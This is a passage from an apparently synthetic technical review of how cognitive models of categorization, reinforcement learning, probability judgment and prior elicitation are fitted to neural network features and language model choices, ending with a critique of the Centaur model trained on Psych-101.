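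|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | γ | 1 |
| Linear prototype | γ and one weight per feature | 457 |
| Quadratic prototype | γ and one weight per feature for each category | 4,561 |
| Exemplar without attention | c and γ | 2 |
| Exemplar with attention | c, γ and one weight per feature | 458 |
| Network's own output | γ | 1 |

The last row is a baseline that uses the network's output probabilities in the choice rule instead of similarities, so it tests how well the network's own process predicts people's choices. The other models replace that process with a psychological one. Their similarity function uses squared distance, so similarity falls with distance along a bell curve rather than Shepard's exponential.

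The representation affected the fit much more than the choice of categorization model. Models using AlexNet or DenseNet features predicted people's choices well, while those using pixels, HOG or BiGAN predicted them poorly. In the preprint, switching to classifier features roughly halved the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the observed choices are under a model. DenseNet's features gave the best fits. With every representation, the better prototype models fit about as well as the better of the two exemplar models.

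Much of the advantage of classifier features may arise because people usually chose the correct category. Features that separate the ten categories will therefore predict most of their choices, and only AlexNet and DenseNet had learned to separate exactly these categories.

Images on which people disagree are therefore a better test. On about 8,800 images with high agreement, DenseNet's output matched people about as well as the cognitive models did. On the other 1,200 or so, the Quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model were better than DenseNet's output at ranking the categories by how many people chose them. The best prototype model was also 3% better than the network's output, and 2% better than the exemplar model, at identifying people's second most common choice.

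These images are ambiguous partly because they are small and blurred. CIFAR-10H directly measures which categories people confuse, which is not quite the same as measuring typicality. A penguin is an atypical bird, but nobody would call a clear picture of one a frog.

### Why the verdict on prototypes changed

In laboratory experiments with simple artificial shapes, exemplar models have usually predicted people's choices better than prototype models. With network representations, one research group has reported three different results. In 2017 an exemplar model fitted best. The 2019 preprint says that prototype models "outperform" exemplar models, and the 2020 published paper says only that they "can perform comparably".

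The last two conclusions differ less than they seem to. In the preprint, the best model for each representation was a prototype model, hence "outperform", but the prototype and exemplar families did equally well on average, which fits "comparably". Comparing only the best models also favored the prototype family, because it had more variants and because only prototype models could have separate weights for each category. The corresponding exemplar model would have taken too much computation. The published paper adds simulations that give a reason to expect a tie, which may explain its weaker claim.

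A prototype model that fails with one representation can succeed with another. Suppose category A has members at −1 and 1 on a line, and both members of B are at 0. The average of each category is 0, so a prototype model cannot tell them apart, but an exemplar model can. If each item gets a second feature, the square of its position, the members of A move to (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and those of B stay at (0, 0). A's average is now (0, 1), and each member of A is closer to it than to B's average, so the prototype model can separate the categories with the same process as before.

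The simulations show the same effect with randomly generated categories. When complex categories had few dimensions, exemplar models increasingly outperformed prototype models as the number of training items grew. With many dimensions and many training items, the two types of model did equally well. Laboratory experiments usually resemble the low-dimensional case, while photographs resemble the high-dimensional one.

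Training a network to classify favours prototype models, because it pushes the categories apart until flat boundaries can separate them. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models on pixels and HOG features, which were not trained to have flat boundaries. This is limited evidence, because both kinds of model fitted people's judgements poorly with those features. The comparison shows which categorization process works with a given network's features, but the result may not hold for people's own mental representations.

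### Rocks with a known learning history

In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) tested the same two theories with a representation that came mostly from people. They taught novices to sort photographs of rocks into ten types, such as granite and obsidian, using nine examples of each. They tested the learners immediately and again about a week later, and analysed data from the 58 who came back. The tests included the training rocks, new rocks, and copies of training photographs that the researchers had rotated, cropped and made lighter or darker.

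People classified the training rocks best, the edited copies next best and the new rocks worst. All three sets of rocks were about equally far from the category averages, so a pure prototype model does not predict this order. Adding rote memory for individual training rocks would explain good performance on those rocks but not on the copies. An exemplar model predicts better performance on both than on the new rocks, because a copy is very similar to the rock it came from.

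The researchers placed each rock on eight dimensions derived from similarity ratings and five more that people rated directly. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that increases with the number of fitted parameters. On the immediate test, the criterion was 39,952 for the exemplar model, which had only seven fitted parameters, 41,090 for prototypes with rote memory, and 45,304 for prototypes alone. The order was the same a week later.

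Nosofsky and colleagues give three reasons why the CIFAR-10H results might differ from theirs. First, a network's late activations may not be the basic features from which people build objects. Second, the best-fitting prototype models had ten times as many free parameters as the exemplar model. Third, nobody knows which birds and trucks the participants had seen before, so the researchers could not build the exemplar model from the right examples. The second reason does not apply to the Linear prototype model, which has one weight per feature, as the exemplar model with attention does. The third is hard to rule out with any familiar category.

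Other experiments have favoured prototypes. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* trained people to remember particular pairings of animals and scenes, which should encourage them to store exemplars. A prototype model still fitted 41 of the 71 participants best, and an exemplar model only 14. People may use different processes in different tasks, so if a network's features work better with a prototype model than an exemplar model, or the reverse, that is not by itself evidence against the features.

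A network can also be trained to place objects in a human psychological space. Sanders and Nosofsky (2020), in *Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space*, trained image networks to do this for rocks, using coordinates that multidimensional scaling had derived from people's judgments. Such a network can place new rocks in the space without new ratings. As with other networks trained on human judgments, its agreement with people is not independent evidence of a shared representation.

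### Typicality in language models

Typicality ratings were part of the original argument for prototypes, but exemplar models also predict graded ratings. Prototype and exemplar models can both be run on a language model's activations, and they may give different results from the measures researchers have used so far. Shani and colleagues found weak correlations with human typicality when they measured how close each item was to the word "bird". The studies that tested language models on Rosch's ratings used the models' output probabilities.

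Suppose a language model represents robins at 1 on a line, sparrows at 2, ducks at 5 and penguins at 8, with the word "bird" at 7. The penguin is the most typical bird if typicality means closeness to the word, but the duck is the most typical if it means closeness to the average of the four birds, which is 4. If typicality is a bird's summed similarity to the other three, with similarity exp(−d) at distance d, the sparrow comes first with 0.42, followed by the robin with 0.39, the duck with 0.12 and the penguin with 0.05.

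Only the last order is close to people's, although all three come from the same activations. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of process more than the model's representation. The same may be true of a high score if a researcher tried all three measures and reported the best.

### Weights that depend on context

The generalized context model uses one set of attention weights for a whole task, but people shift their attention from moment to moment. For example, a picture of a deer changed which of three other pictures seemed the odd one out to them. Born and colleagues' context-dependent similarity measure accounts for such shifts by calculating new attention weights from the context picture. The measure can strengthen any direction in the network's space, whereas people seem to attend to particular dimensions.

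Their comparison also separates the contributions of the network and the fitting. The table gives the proportion of held-out odd-one-out choices that each version predicted, where guessing would give 0.33.

| Network | As trained | With a fixed fitted transformation | With weights that depend on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SigLIP | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| ViT | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

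Before any fitting, DINOv2 had 63% of its final advantage over guessing, SigLIP had 39% and ViT had 26%. The rest came from fitting more than nine million weights to about a million training trials. A penalty kept the fitted similarities close to the network's original ones.

When the researchers instead started from versions of the three networks that some of the team had previously tuned to human similarity judgments, the final scores were almost the same, at 0.69, 0.69 and 0.67. The fit uses so much human data that the score is little help in telling which network was originally closer to people.

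The choices also come from a slightly different task. People picked the two pictures most similar to a central one, and Born and colleagues assumed that those two were also more similar to each other than to the unchosen pictures. That isn't necessarily true, since a horse-drawn cart might resemble a deer in one way and a canoe in another.

### How much of the match belongs to the network?

With DenseNet features, the Quadratic prototype model has 4,561 parameters fitted to people's choices, but people disagreed much about only around 1,200 of the images. Battleday and colleagues chose the fitting settings by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to four-fifths of the images and testing it on the rest. For the final scores, however, they averaged the five sets of fitted parameters and applied them to all the images, so each image had been used to fit four of the five sets behind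 its own prediction. They also used the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and the results changed little. But that penalty is mild with half a million judgments. An improvement over the Linear model of less than 0.01 log units per judgment is enough to justify the Quadratic model's ten times as many weights.

Even so, the weights alone cannot explain the match, so the classifier's features must contribute to it. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the Quadratic model could fit about 30,000 weights to pixels, far more than it could fit to DenseNet's features, but it still predicted people's categorizations poorly from pixels.

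The group's first study allows a rough estimate of how much. In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) used 302,778 judgments of whether 2,037 small images showed a bird or a plane, and ran the models on three layers of AlexNet. The table shows the results for the last layer. Guessing would have a log-likelihood of about −209,870. The fourth column gives each model's improvement over guessing as a share of the best model's improvement.

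| Model | Fitted numbers | Log-likelihood | Share of best improvement | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | 1 | −173,412 | 68% | 0.63 |
| Network's own output | 1 | −168,152 | 78% | 0.67 |
| Linear prototype | 1,025 | −167,787 | 79% | 0.68 |
| Exemplar without attention | 2 | −162,430 | 89% | 0.71 |
| Quadratic prototype | 2,049 | −160,278 | 93% | 0.70 |
| Exemplar with attention | 1,026 | −156,442 | 100% | 0.73 |

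The exemplar model without attention achieved 89% of the best improvement with only two fitted parameters. It also predicted people's judgments better than the network's own output did, so the advantage of a psychological process does not depend on fitting many weights. The network's features seem to contain more information about human uncertainty than its output uses. Some of the improvement comes from the labelled examples, though, because the exemplar model compares each image with pictures already marked as birds or planes.

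Another way to limit the fitting is to build the cognitive model into the network. In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) replaced the last stage of two image classifiers with a prototype model, an exemplar model or a mixture with several centres per category. They trained the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and used CIFAR-10H only for evaluation. In one classifier, All-CNN, the average error in predicting people's choices fell from 0.78 with the standard final stage to 0.55 with prototypes, 0.57 with exemplars and 0.45 with the best mixture. The mixture predicted people best with about ten centres per category, which places it between the classic prototype and exemplar theories.

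Cross-entropy, the error measure, heavily penalizes overconfidence. If 60% of people call an image a dog and 40% a cat, a model that gives the same probabilities has an error of 0.67, while one that gives 99% to dog and 1% to cat has an error of 1.85. Standard classifiers are often overconfident, and Singh and colleagues did not fit a γ to correct this, as Battleday and colleagues had done for their baseline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more moderate probabilities rather than from a change in which images the network represents as similar. Fitting one γ to every network would show how large that part is. The number of centres also depended partly on the human data, because the researchers reported the mixture that did best.

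If fitted weights reveal a representation that people use generally, weights from one task should help in another. Battleday and colleagues tested this in 2017 by reweighting AlexNet's features to match similarity ratings of 120 of the birds and planes, then running the categorization models on the reweighted features. The simplest prototype model improved on the first two layers, but the best model, an exemplar model with attention, got worse. Its correlation on the last layer fell from 0.73 to 0.60. They suggest that the reweighting removed features that matter little for similarity but still help people tell birds from planes.

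The reason may be that people attend to different features in each case, as with the similarity weights that failed to transfer from animals to furniture. A good fit in one task is therefore not enough to identify what networks and people share. The Linear prototype model would allow a stricter test with the existing data because it uses the same weights for every category. A researcher could fit these weights to choices among eight of the ten categories and then predict, without refitting, how people confuse the other two.

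## Cognitive models fitted to the choices of language models

Battleday and colleagues ran categorization models on a network's activations to predict people's choices. Researchers can also treat a network as a participant and fit cognitive models to its choices. They write a psychology experiment as text, record the network's choices, fit rival models to them, and compare the best-fitting model's parameters with those fitted to people's choices.

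Many of these experiments use a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines whose chances of paying out the participant has to discover. The standard account of how people learn in this task has two parts. The delta rule updates the value V of the chosen machine after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest outcome. If V is 0.5, α is 0.3 and the machine pays 1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The softmax rule then turns the two values into a probability of choosing machine A:

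P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(V_A − V_B))).

The inverse temperature τ sets how consistently the participant chooses the better machine, like the exponent γ in the Luce–Shepard rule. With τ = 5, the participant chooses a machine worth 0.65 over one worth 0.5 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.75)) = 68%. With τ = 20, the probability rises to 95%.

A program searches for the α and τ that make the recorded choices most probable. It also fits alternative models, such as one that learns nothing and tends to repeat its last choice. Both models predict that a participant who has just won will stay with the same machine, but only the learning model predicts that she will switch after a run of losses. The researcher prefers the model that better predicts choices left out of the fitting. A model's parameters are not very informative unless it wins this comparison.

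### CogBench and the two-step task

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave seven experiments of this kind to 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA-2.

| Task | What the participant does | What the task measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Judges which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior odds; weight on new evidence |
| Horizon task | Chooses between slot machines with one or six choices left | Exploring the less familiar machine; exploring at random |
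| Restless bandit | Tracks which machine is better as this changes, and rates confidence | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | Learns which machines pay in four casinos | Learning rate; learning more from good news than bad |
| Two-step task | Travels to planets to look for treasure | Model-based choice |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and more money later | Preference for the sooner reward |
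| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon that may burst | Risk-taking |

The two-step task separates two ways of learning from reward. The participant boards a spaceship bound for planet X or planet Y, which reaches that planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30%. On arrival, the participant trades with one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure change slowly. A model-free learner repeats whatever choices preceded a reward, while a model-based learner uses knowledge of how the task works, here the odds of reaching each planet.

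The two strategies lead to different choices after an unusual journey. Suppose the participant boards the ship that usually goes to Y, but lands on X and finds treasure. A model-free chooser boards the same ship again because that choice led to treasure. A model-based chooser takes the other ship because it is more likely to go to X.

| Last journey | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
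| Expected planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Expected planet, junk | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unexpected planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Unexpected planet, junk | Other ship | Same ship |

People mix the two strategies. CogBench measures model-based choice by comparing how finding treasure changes the chance of repeating a choice after expected and unexpected journeys.

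On most tasks GPT-4 and Claude 1 earned as much as people, but none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the ten behavioural measures. Nearly all of the seven outscored people on the horizon task while exploring less. In the balloon task, models tended to take every risk or none. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version had the same score in that task but opposite attitudes to risk, a difference that could not be seen from scores alone. Across all 35 models, those trained on human feedback were 11.7% closer to people on the behavioural measures.

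GPT-4 was considerably more model-based than people, but this may be partly because the ships in the prompt are named "the spaceship to planet X" and "the spaceship to planet Y", which reveals where each usually goes. A participant could follow the rule "board the ship named after the planet where you last found treasure" and look model-based without having learned any odds. Reversing the odds, so that the ship named after X usually lands on Y, would show whether a model learns from its journeys or relies on the ships' names.

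### A newer task, with people and reasoning models side by side

CogBench tested models that came out before those that write out long reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested these newer models, including versions of GPT-5, on a task that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then says which one shows red 90% of the time. The presses themselves earn nothing. Forty-six people played 100 games each.

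A perfect player can calculate the probability that each button is the odd one. If the first press of button A shows red, for example, the probability for A rises from 0.25 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375. The best strategy is always to press the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games.

People and the best language models both succeeded about 61% of the time, but the success rates alone don't show how their errors differed. People lost 1.5 percentage points through poor choices of which button to press and 5.8 through poor use of the evidence. Models using extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through poor button choices and 2.9 through poor use of the evidence.

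Guiomar and colleagues then fitted the same cognitive model to each player. Its memory parameter, β, sets how much weight the player gives to old evidence. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago has exp(−βk) of its full weight. With β = 0.5, for example, a result from three rounds ago has 22% of its full weight. When β is negative, early evidence counts for more than late evidence, and when β is 0, all evidence counts equally. A second parameter, κ, sets how decisively the player acts on the evidence at the end. If β is 0 and the player has no favourite button, the chance of naming a button is proportional to its probability raised to the power κ. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, a player names the leading button 60% of the time when κ is 1 and 96% of the time when κ is 3.

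Extended reasoning usually moved β towards 0 and raised κ, which Guiomar and colleagues describe as a shift towards the human-like region. But a perfect player also has a β of 0 and a high κ, so almost any improvement in play would move a model in the same direction. The opposite patterns of loss are better evidence, and they suggest that people and models play differently.

### Can the fit recover what produced the choices?

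A fitting program returns a value for every parameter, even when the choices contain no information about it. Researchers check for this problem with parameter recovery. They pick parameter values, simulate choices from the cognitive model, fit the model to those choices, and see whether the estimates match the original values.

Different parameter values in a cognitive model can predict the same choices, so fitting the model to a language model's choices may not reveal what the language model values. Murthy and colleagues fitted a model of polite speech to language models in 2025 to expose trade-offs between values. In such a model, a speaker commenting on a friend's bad cake might score each remark as w × informativeness + (1 − w) × kindness, then choose by softmax after multiplying the scores by τ. "It was bad" scores 1 for informativeness and 0 for kindness, and "it was good" scores the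 reverse. A speaker with w = 0.6 and τ = 5 gives the blunt answer 73% of the time, and so does a speaker with w = 0.75 and τ = 2. With only these two remarks, no amount of data can show how much the speaker values informativeness. Adding a third remark that scores 0.8 for informativeness and 0.6 for kindness would distinguish the speakers, because the first prefers it to the blunt remark while the second scores them equally.

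Guiomar and colleagues ran this check and generally recovered their parameters from simulated games, except for β when players chose almost at random. If κ is near 0, the player ignores the evidence when naming a button, so how well she remembers it hardly affects her choices. Comparing such a model's memory with a person's would therefore mean little.

Model recovery applies the same check to the choice between theories. The researcher simulates choices from each rival theory and counts how often the comparison identifies the theory that generated them. The simulated odd-one-out choices described earlier were a test of this kind, and the comparison often identified the wrong network. The model that Guiomar and colleagues used predicted held-out choices better than a baseline for all 38 players, including the perfect one. But the baseline was based only on how often each player chose each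 button, so beating it does not rule out other theories of how players use evidence.

A cognitive model can fit choices badly even when it fits better than its rivals. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets, in 200 runs of 100 choices per condition. When each planet gave a reward a quarter of the time, the language models mostly settled on one planet, whereas people in earlier research had divided their choices evenly. With output randomness at its lowest setting, the language models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of losses.

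Wang and colleagues fitted a model with a delta rule for learning and a softmax for choice to language models' choices. The learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22, and the inverse temperatures were all about 4.999, just below the fitting procedure's maximum of 5. They interpret this as slow learning with nearly deterministic choice, but say the inverse temperatures might be near the maximum because the model is misspecified.

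A short calculation suggests that the fitted model is misspecified. If a payoff counts as 1 and a miss as 0, the value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time fluctuates around 0.25, while the neglected planet stays near its starting value of 0. With τ = 5, the softmax rule gives the favoured planet a 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)) = 78% chance of being chosen. The fitted model therefore predicts a switch on about 22% of choices, several times the rate at which DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after losses. A τ of about 14 would match their rate, but the fitting procedure did not allow a value that high. When one planet paid off 75% of the time, a model with τ = 5 can choose the better planet 98% of the time, close to what the language models did.

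A tendency to repeat the last choice could explain why the language models keep making the same choice in both conditions, without an extreme inverse temperature (τ). Wang and colleagues propose adding this tendency to the cognitive model. Until someone tests the two explanations against each other, the fitted inverse temperatures should not be compared with human ones. The learning rates are also doubtful, because if adjusting one parameter is not enough to fit the choices, the fitting procedure may distort another to compensate.

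### Probability judgments that do not add up

Other studies compare language models with a theory of how people judge probabilities. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0 and
P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

On average, people's answers satisfy the first identity but not the second, for which the total is reliably above zero. In general, the total grows with the number of plus signs in excess of minus signs, and it is about twice as large with two extra plus signs as with one. People also give different answers when they judge the same event repeatedly. Their answers vary most for events they judge about 50% likely and least for events they consider almost certain or almost impossible, so a graph of variance against mean is an inverted U.

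The Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgment, explains both patterns. It assumes that people imagine N instances, count how many include the event, and combine the count with a prior that favours middling probabilities. If θ is the underlying probability and b is the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

(Nθ + b) / (N + 2b),

and its variance is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2b)². With N = 8 and b = 1, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1. Each plus sign in an identity therefore adds 0.1 and each minus sign removes 0.1, whatever the events are. If A has a probability of 0.5, "B and not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.7, the average judgments are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, which leaves 0.10 in the second identity instead of zero. The variance is 0.02 when θ is 0.5 and only 0.007 when it is 0.1, which gives the inverted U.

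Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as cold or rainy weather in England, and repeated each question five times. All four models showed both human patterns, and the larger models' judgments were more coherent. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training to predict the next word makes a model perform something like the sampler's inference.

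The resemblance is clear but does little to identify the process. In a rival theory, people count their samples without any prior but misread each one with probability d. The average judgment is then (1 − 2d)θ + d, which for d = 0.1 is 0.8θ + 0.1, the same as before. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not distinguish the two theories, and that a person who answered 0.5 to everything would deviate from the identities in a similar way. The inverted U also does little to identify the process, because answers between 0 and 1 cannot vary much if their average is close to either end. If they average 0.02, for example, their variance cannot exceed 0.02 × 0.98, whatever process produces them.

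Current models can be far more coherent, at least on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X|z).

Here z is something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source with a given track record is careful. Each model first judged P(X) directly, then judged each term on the right side of the equation in separate conversations. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one calculated from these terms by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and their errors went in different directions on different items.

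The sampler can account for errors in both directions. With two possible states, it predicts that the direct answer will be higher than the combined one when the likelier state is the one that makes X more probable, and lower otherwise. Suppose a source is careful with probability 0.8, and X has a probability of 0.9 if it is careful and 0.1 if it is not. Judgments of 0.8θ + 0.1 would give 0.69 directly and 0.65 by combination. Sorting Potash's items this way would test the theory on current models, though noisy counting predicts the same averages. Potash compared the models with probability theory, not people, so the results do not show whether the remaining errors are human-like.

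### Sampling a model's priors

A Bayesian account of judgment needs a prior, the probability a person gives each possibility before seeing the data. Psychologists estimate priors with iterated learning, which resembles the game of telephone. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this method to GPT-4. To find GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and its answer, asked again, and continued this way for 12 rounds.

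In each round, the guesser makes a guess h from data d, and the experimenter then generates new data from that guess. If the guesser samples from its posterior p(h|d) and the experimenter samples from p(d|h), the pair (d, h) eventually follows the joint distribution p(d|h)·p(h). The guesses alone then follow the prior p(h), wherever the chain began. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

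GPT-4's priors looked like people's for the strength of causes, the bias of coins and everyday quantities such as the running times of films. For causes and coins, the researchers compared the priors by eye, because the human results were available only as pictures. For causes, they also used the recovered prior in a Bayesian model to predict new judgments by GPT-4. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's judgments at 0.86, barely better than the 0.85 from a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. The improvement was larger for causes that prevent an effect, from 0.72 to 0.79.

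The coin prior was U-shaped, as in people, with most coins expected to land nearly always heads or nearly always tails. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a system without such a prior could produce the same result by repeating the proportion it sees. If this system is told that 7 of 10 flips were heads, it predicts 70 heads in 100. The experimenter then flips a simulated coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times and reports the new count. The count drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10, after which it cannot change. Chains that start at 7 heads end at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time, so the final distribution depends on the starting point and not on a prior.

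Cui and Yu ran this check by starting the chains in different places. GPT-4o-mini's final distribution followed the starting count, as it would if the model were repeating proportions. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached distributions centred on fair coins from every starting count. For lifespans, every model reached a similar distribution from every starting age, so the lifespan priors are more trustworthy than the coin prior. The same check would be worth running on people, since their U-shaped prior for coins could also come from repeating proportions.

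A related method recovers categories using Markov chain Monte Carlo, with the participant as judge. The experimenter shows the current item and a proposed alternative, for example two colours, and asks which is the better colour for an apple. The chosen colour becomes the current item, and the experimenter proposes another. The chosen colours form a sample from the judge's category. If red and green are the only colours and the judge chooses red three times out of four, about three-quarters of the sample will be red. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths extended the method from people to language models in 2024.

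The method also assumes that the judge's choices are probabilistic. If a language model always preferred red, the chain would stay on red once it got there, and the model's category would seem to contain only red. Repeating a comparison between red and green many times would reveal this problem, because a probabilistic judge should sometimes choose green. Starting chains from several colours would not reveal it, because they would all end on red.

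### Different prompts and familiar tasks

The parameters fitted to a person's choices change somewhat between sessions, but those fitted to a language model's choices can change when a researcher adds one sentence to the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked five models to take a step back and consider the principles behind the problem before answering, and their average score for model-based choice more than doubled. Ku and colleagues report that language models choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reason step by step, but noisily when they don't. A fitted parameter therefore describes a model together with a prompt, so a comparison with people depends on the researcher's prompt.

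Potash measured how much wording matters by asking some questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but after correcting for variation between wordings, Potash could not distinguish GLM's remaining incoherence from zero, while Gemini's was clearly present. Averaging over wordings would therefore make GLM look much more coherent, but Gemini's judgments would still be incoherent. Studies of choice could use the same design, fitting the parameters separately for each wording and comparing the differences between wordings with the differences between people.

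The models' training text may also have included descriptions of the experiments. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) advises researchers to use new items that cannot have been in that text. CogBench generates new numbers for most of its tasks, so a model cannot have memorized the answers to them. But psychologists have used the two-step task since 2011, and a model that recognizes it could reproduce the published pattern of staying and switching without the learning process that the pattern is supposed to indicate. New numbers or a new cover story may not prevent this. A better test would be to change the rules so that the familiar pattern loses money, and check whether the model still produces it.

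## Networks trained to predict human choices

Researchers can also train a network on people's choices and test whether it predicts new choices better than established cognitive models do. If it does, it has learned regularities in human behaviour that those models miss, but it may not represent the tasks as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known network of this kind, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They consider a model that can predict behaviour in any domain an important step towards a unified theory of cognition.

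### Psych-101 and Centaur

Centaur learned from Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. These include slot-machine tasks, gambles, memory tests and category learning. Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments into plain text by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, from the instructions through every trial, with details such as which key the participant pressed and how many points she got.

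They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left its weights W unchanged and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where X is the layer's input, Y is its output and α sets the size of the correction. The matrix L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. Across the whole network, the corrections add 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training adjusted them to make the human responses more probable and ignored errors in predicting the rest of the text.

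Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. They also tested Centaur on experiments not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
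|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

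The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, however, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants in an experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists typically fit each participant separately. If half the participants have a learning rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, a shared rate of 0.5 fits none of them. Centaur also has the same parameters for everyone, but its input includes each participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust to fast and slow learners. Some of its advantage may therefore come from recognizing differences between people rather than from a better account of how each person learns. In the task with three machines, the cognitive model was a weak baseline because it used parameters from a task with two and did little better than guessing, which scores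 1.10.

Binz and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal representations more like human brain activity. For 94 people scanned during the two-step task, Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. Centaur had been trained on other versions of this task, so its activations may simply have carried more information about choices and rewards. On scans of five people reading unrelated sentences, Centaur's advantage was barely significant when the researchers pooled all the layers (p = 0.045) and not significant in any single layer.

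### Which information the predictions use

A network might predict choices well while ignoring most of what the participants saw. Many people tend to repeat their choices, for example, so copying the last response can be a good guess. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when its input described no task. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices from its input.

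In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or deleted everything except the participant's choices. With missing or misleading instructions, Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

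Changing the text did affect Centaur, which predicted significantly better with the original in every comparison. Deleting the instructions also leaves much of the task in place. In one experiment, where people learned which trees to plant in two gardens, the description of each trial still gives the tree's leafiness and branchiness, the garden, the participant's choice and the points. The instruction to answer J is also a doubtful test, because Centaur learned to predict what participants do, not to obey instructions. If a participant has been pressing other keys as well, the best prediction is that she will keep doing so. Her first choice would be a fairer test, since no earlier behaviour contradicts the instruction.

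Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not responded to questions about these results by publication. Their original paper offers a partial answer. Centaur did well on new experiments, which it should not have done if it relied only on quirks of its training experiments. However, people may also repeat their responses in new experiments, so a habit of copying the last response could work there too.

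Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested more ways of removing information, using eight smaller networks that they had trained on Psych-101. For an experiment with k options, they calculated the share of the network's advantage over guessing that survived:

R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text).

For example, if a network scores 0.45 on a two-option task with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, R is 0.20/0.24, or about 0.84. The table gives averages over 27 experiments.

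| What the network could read | R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
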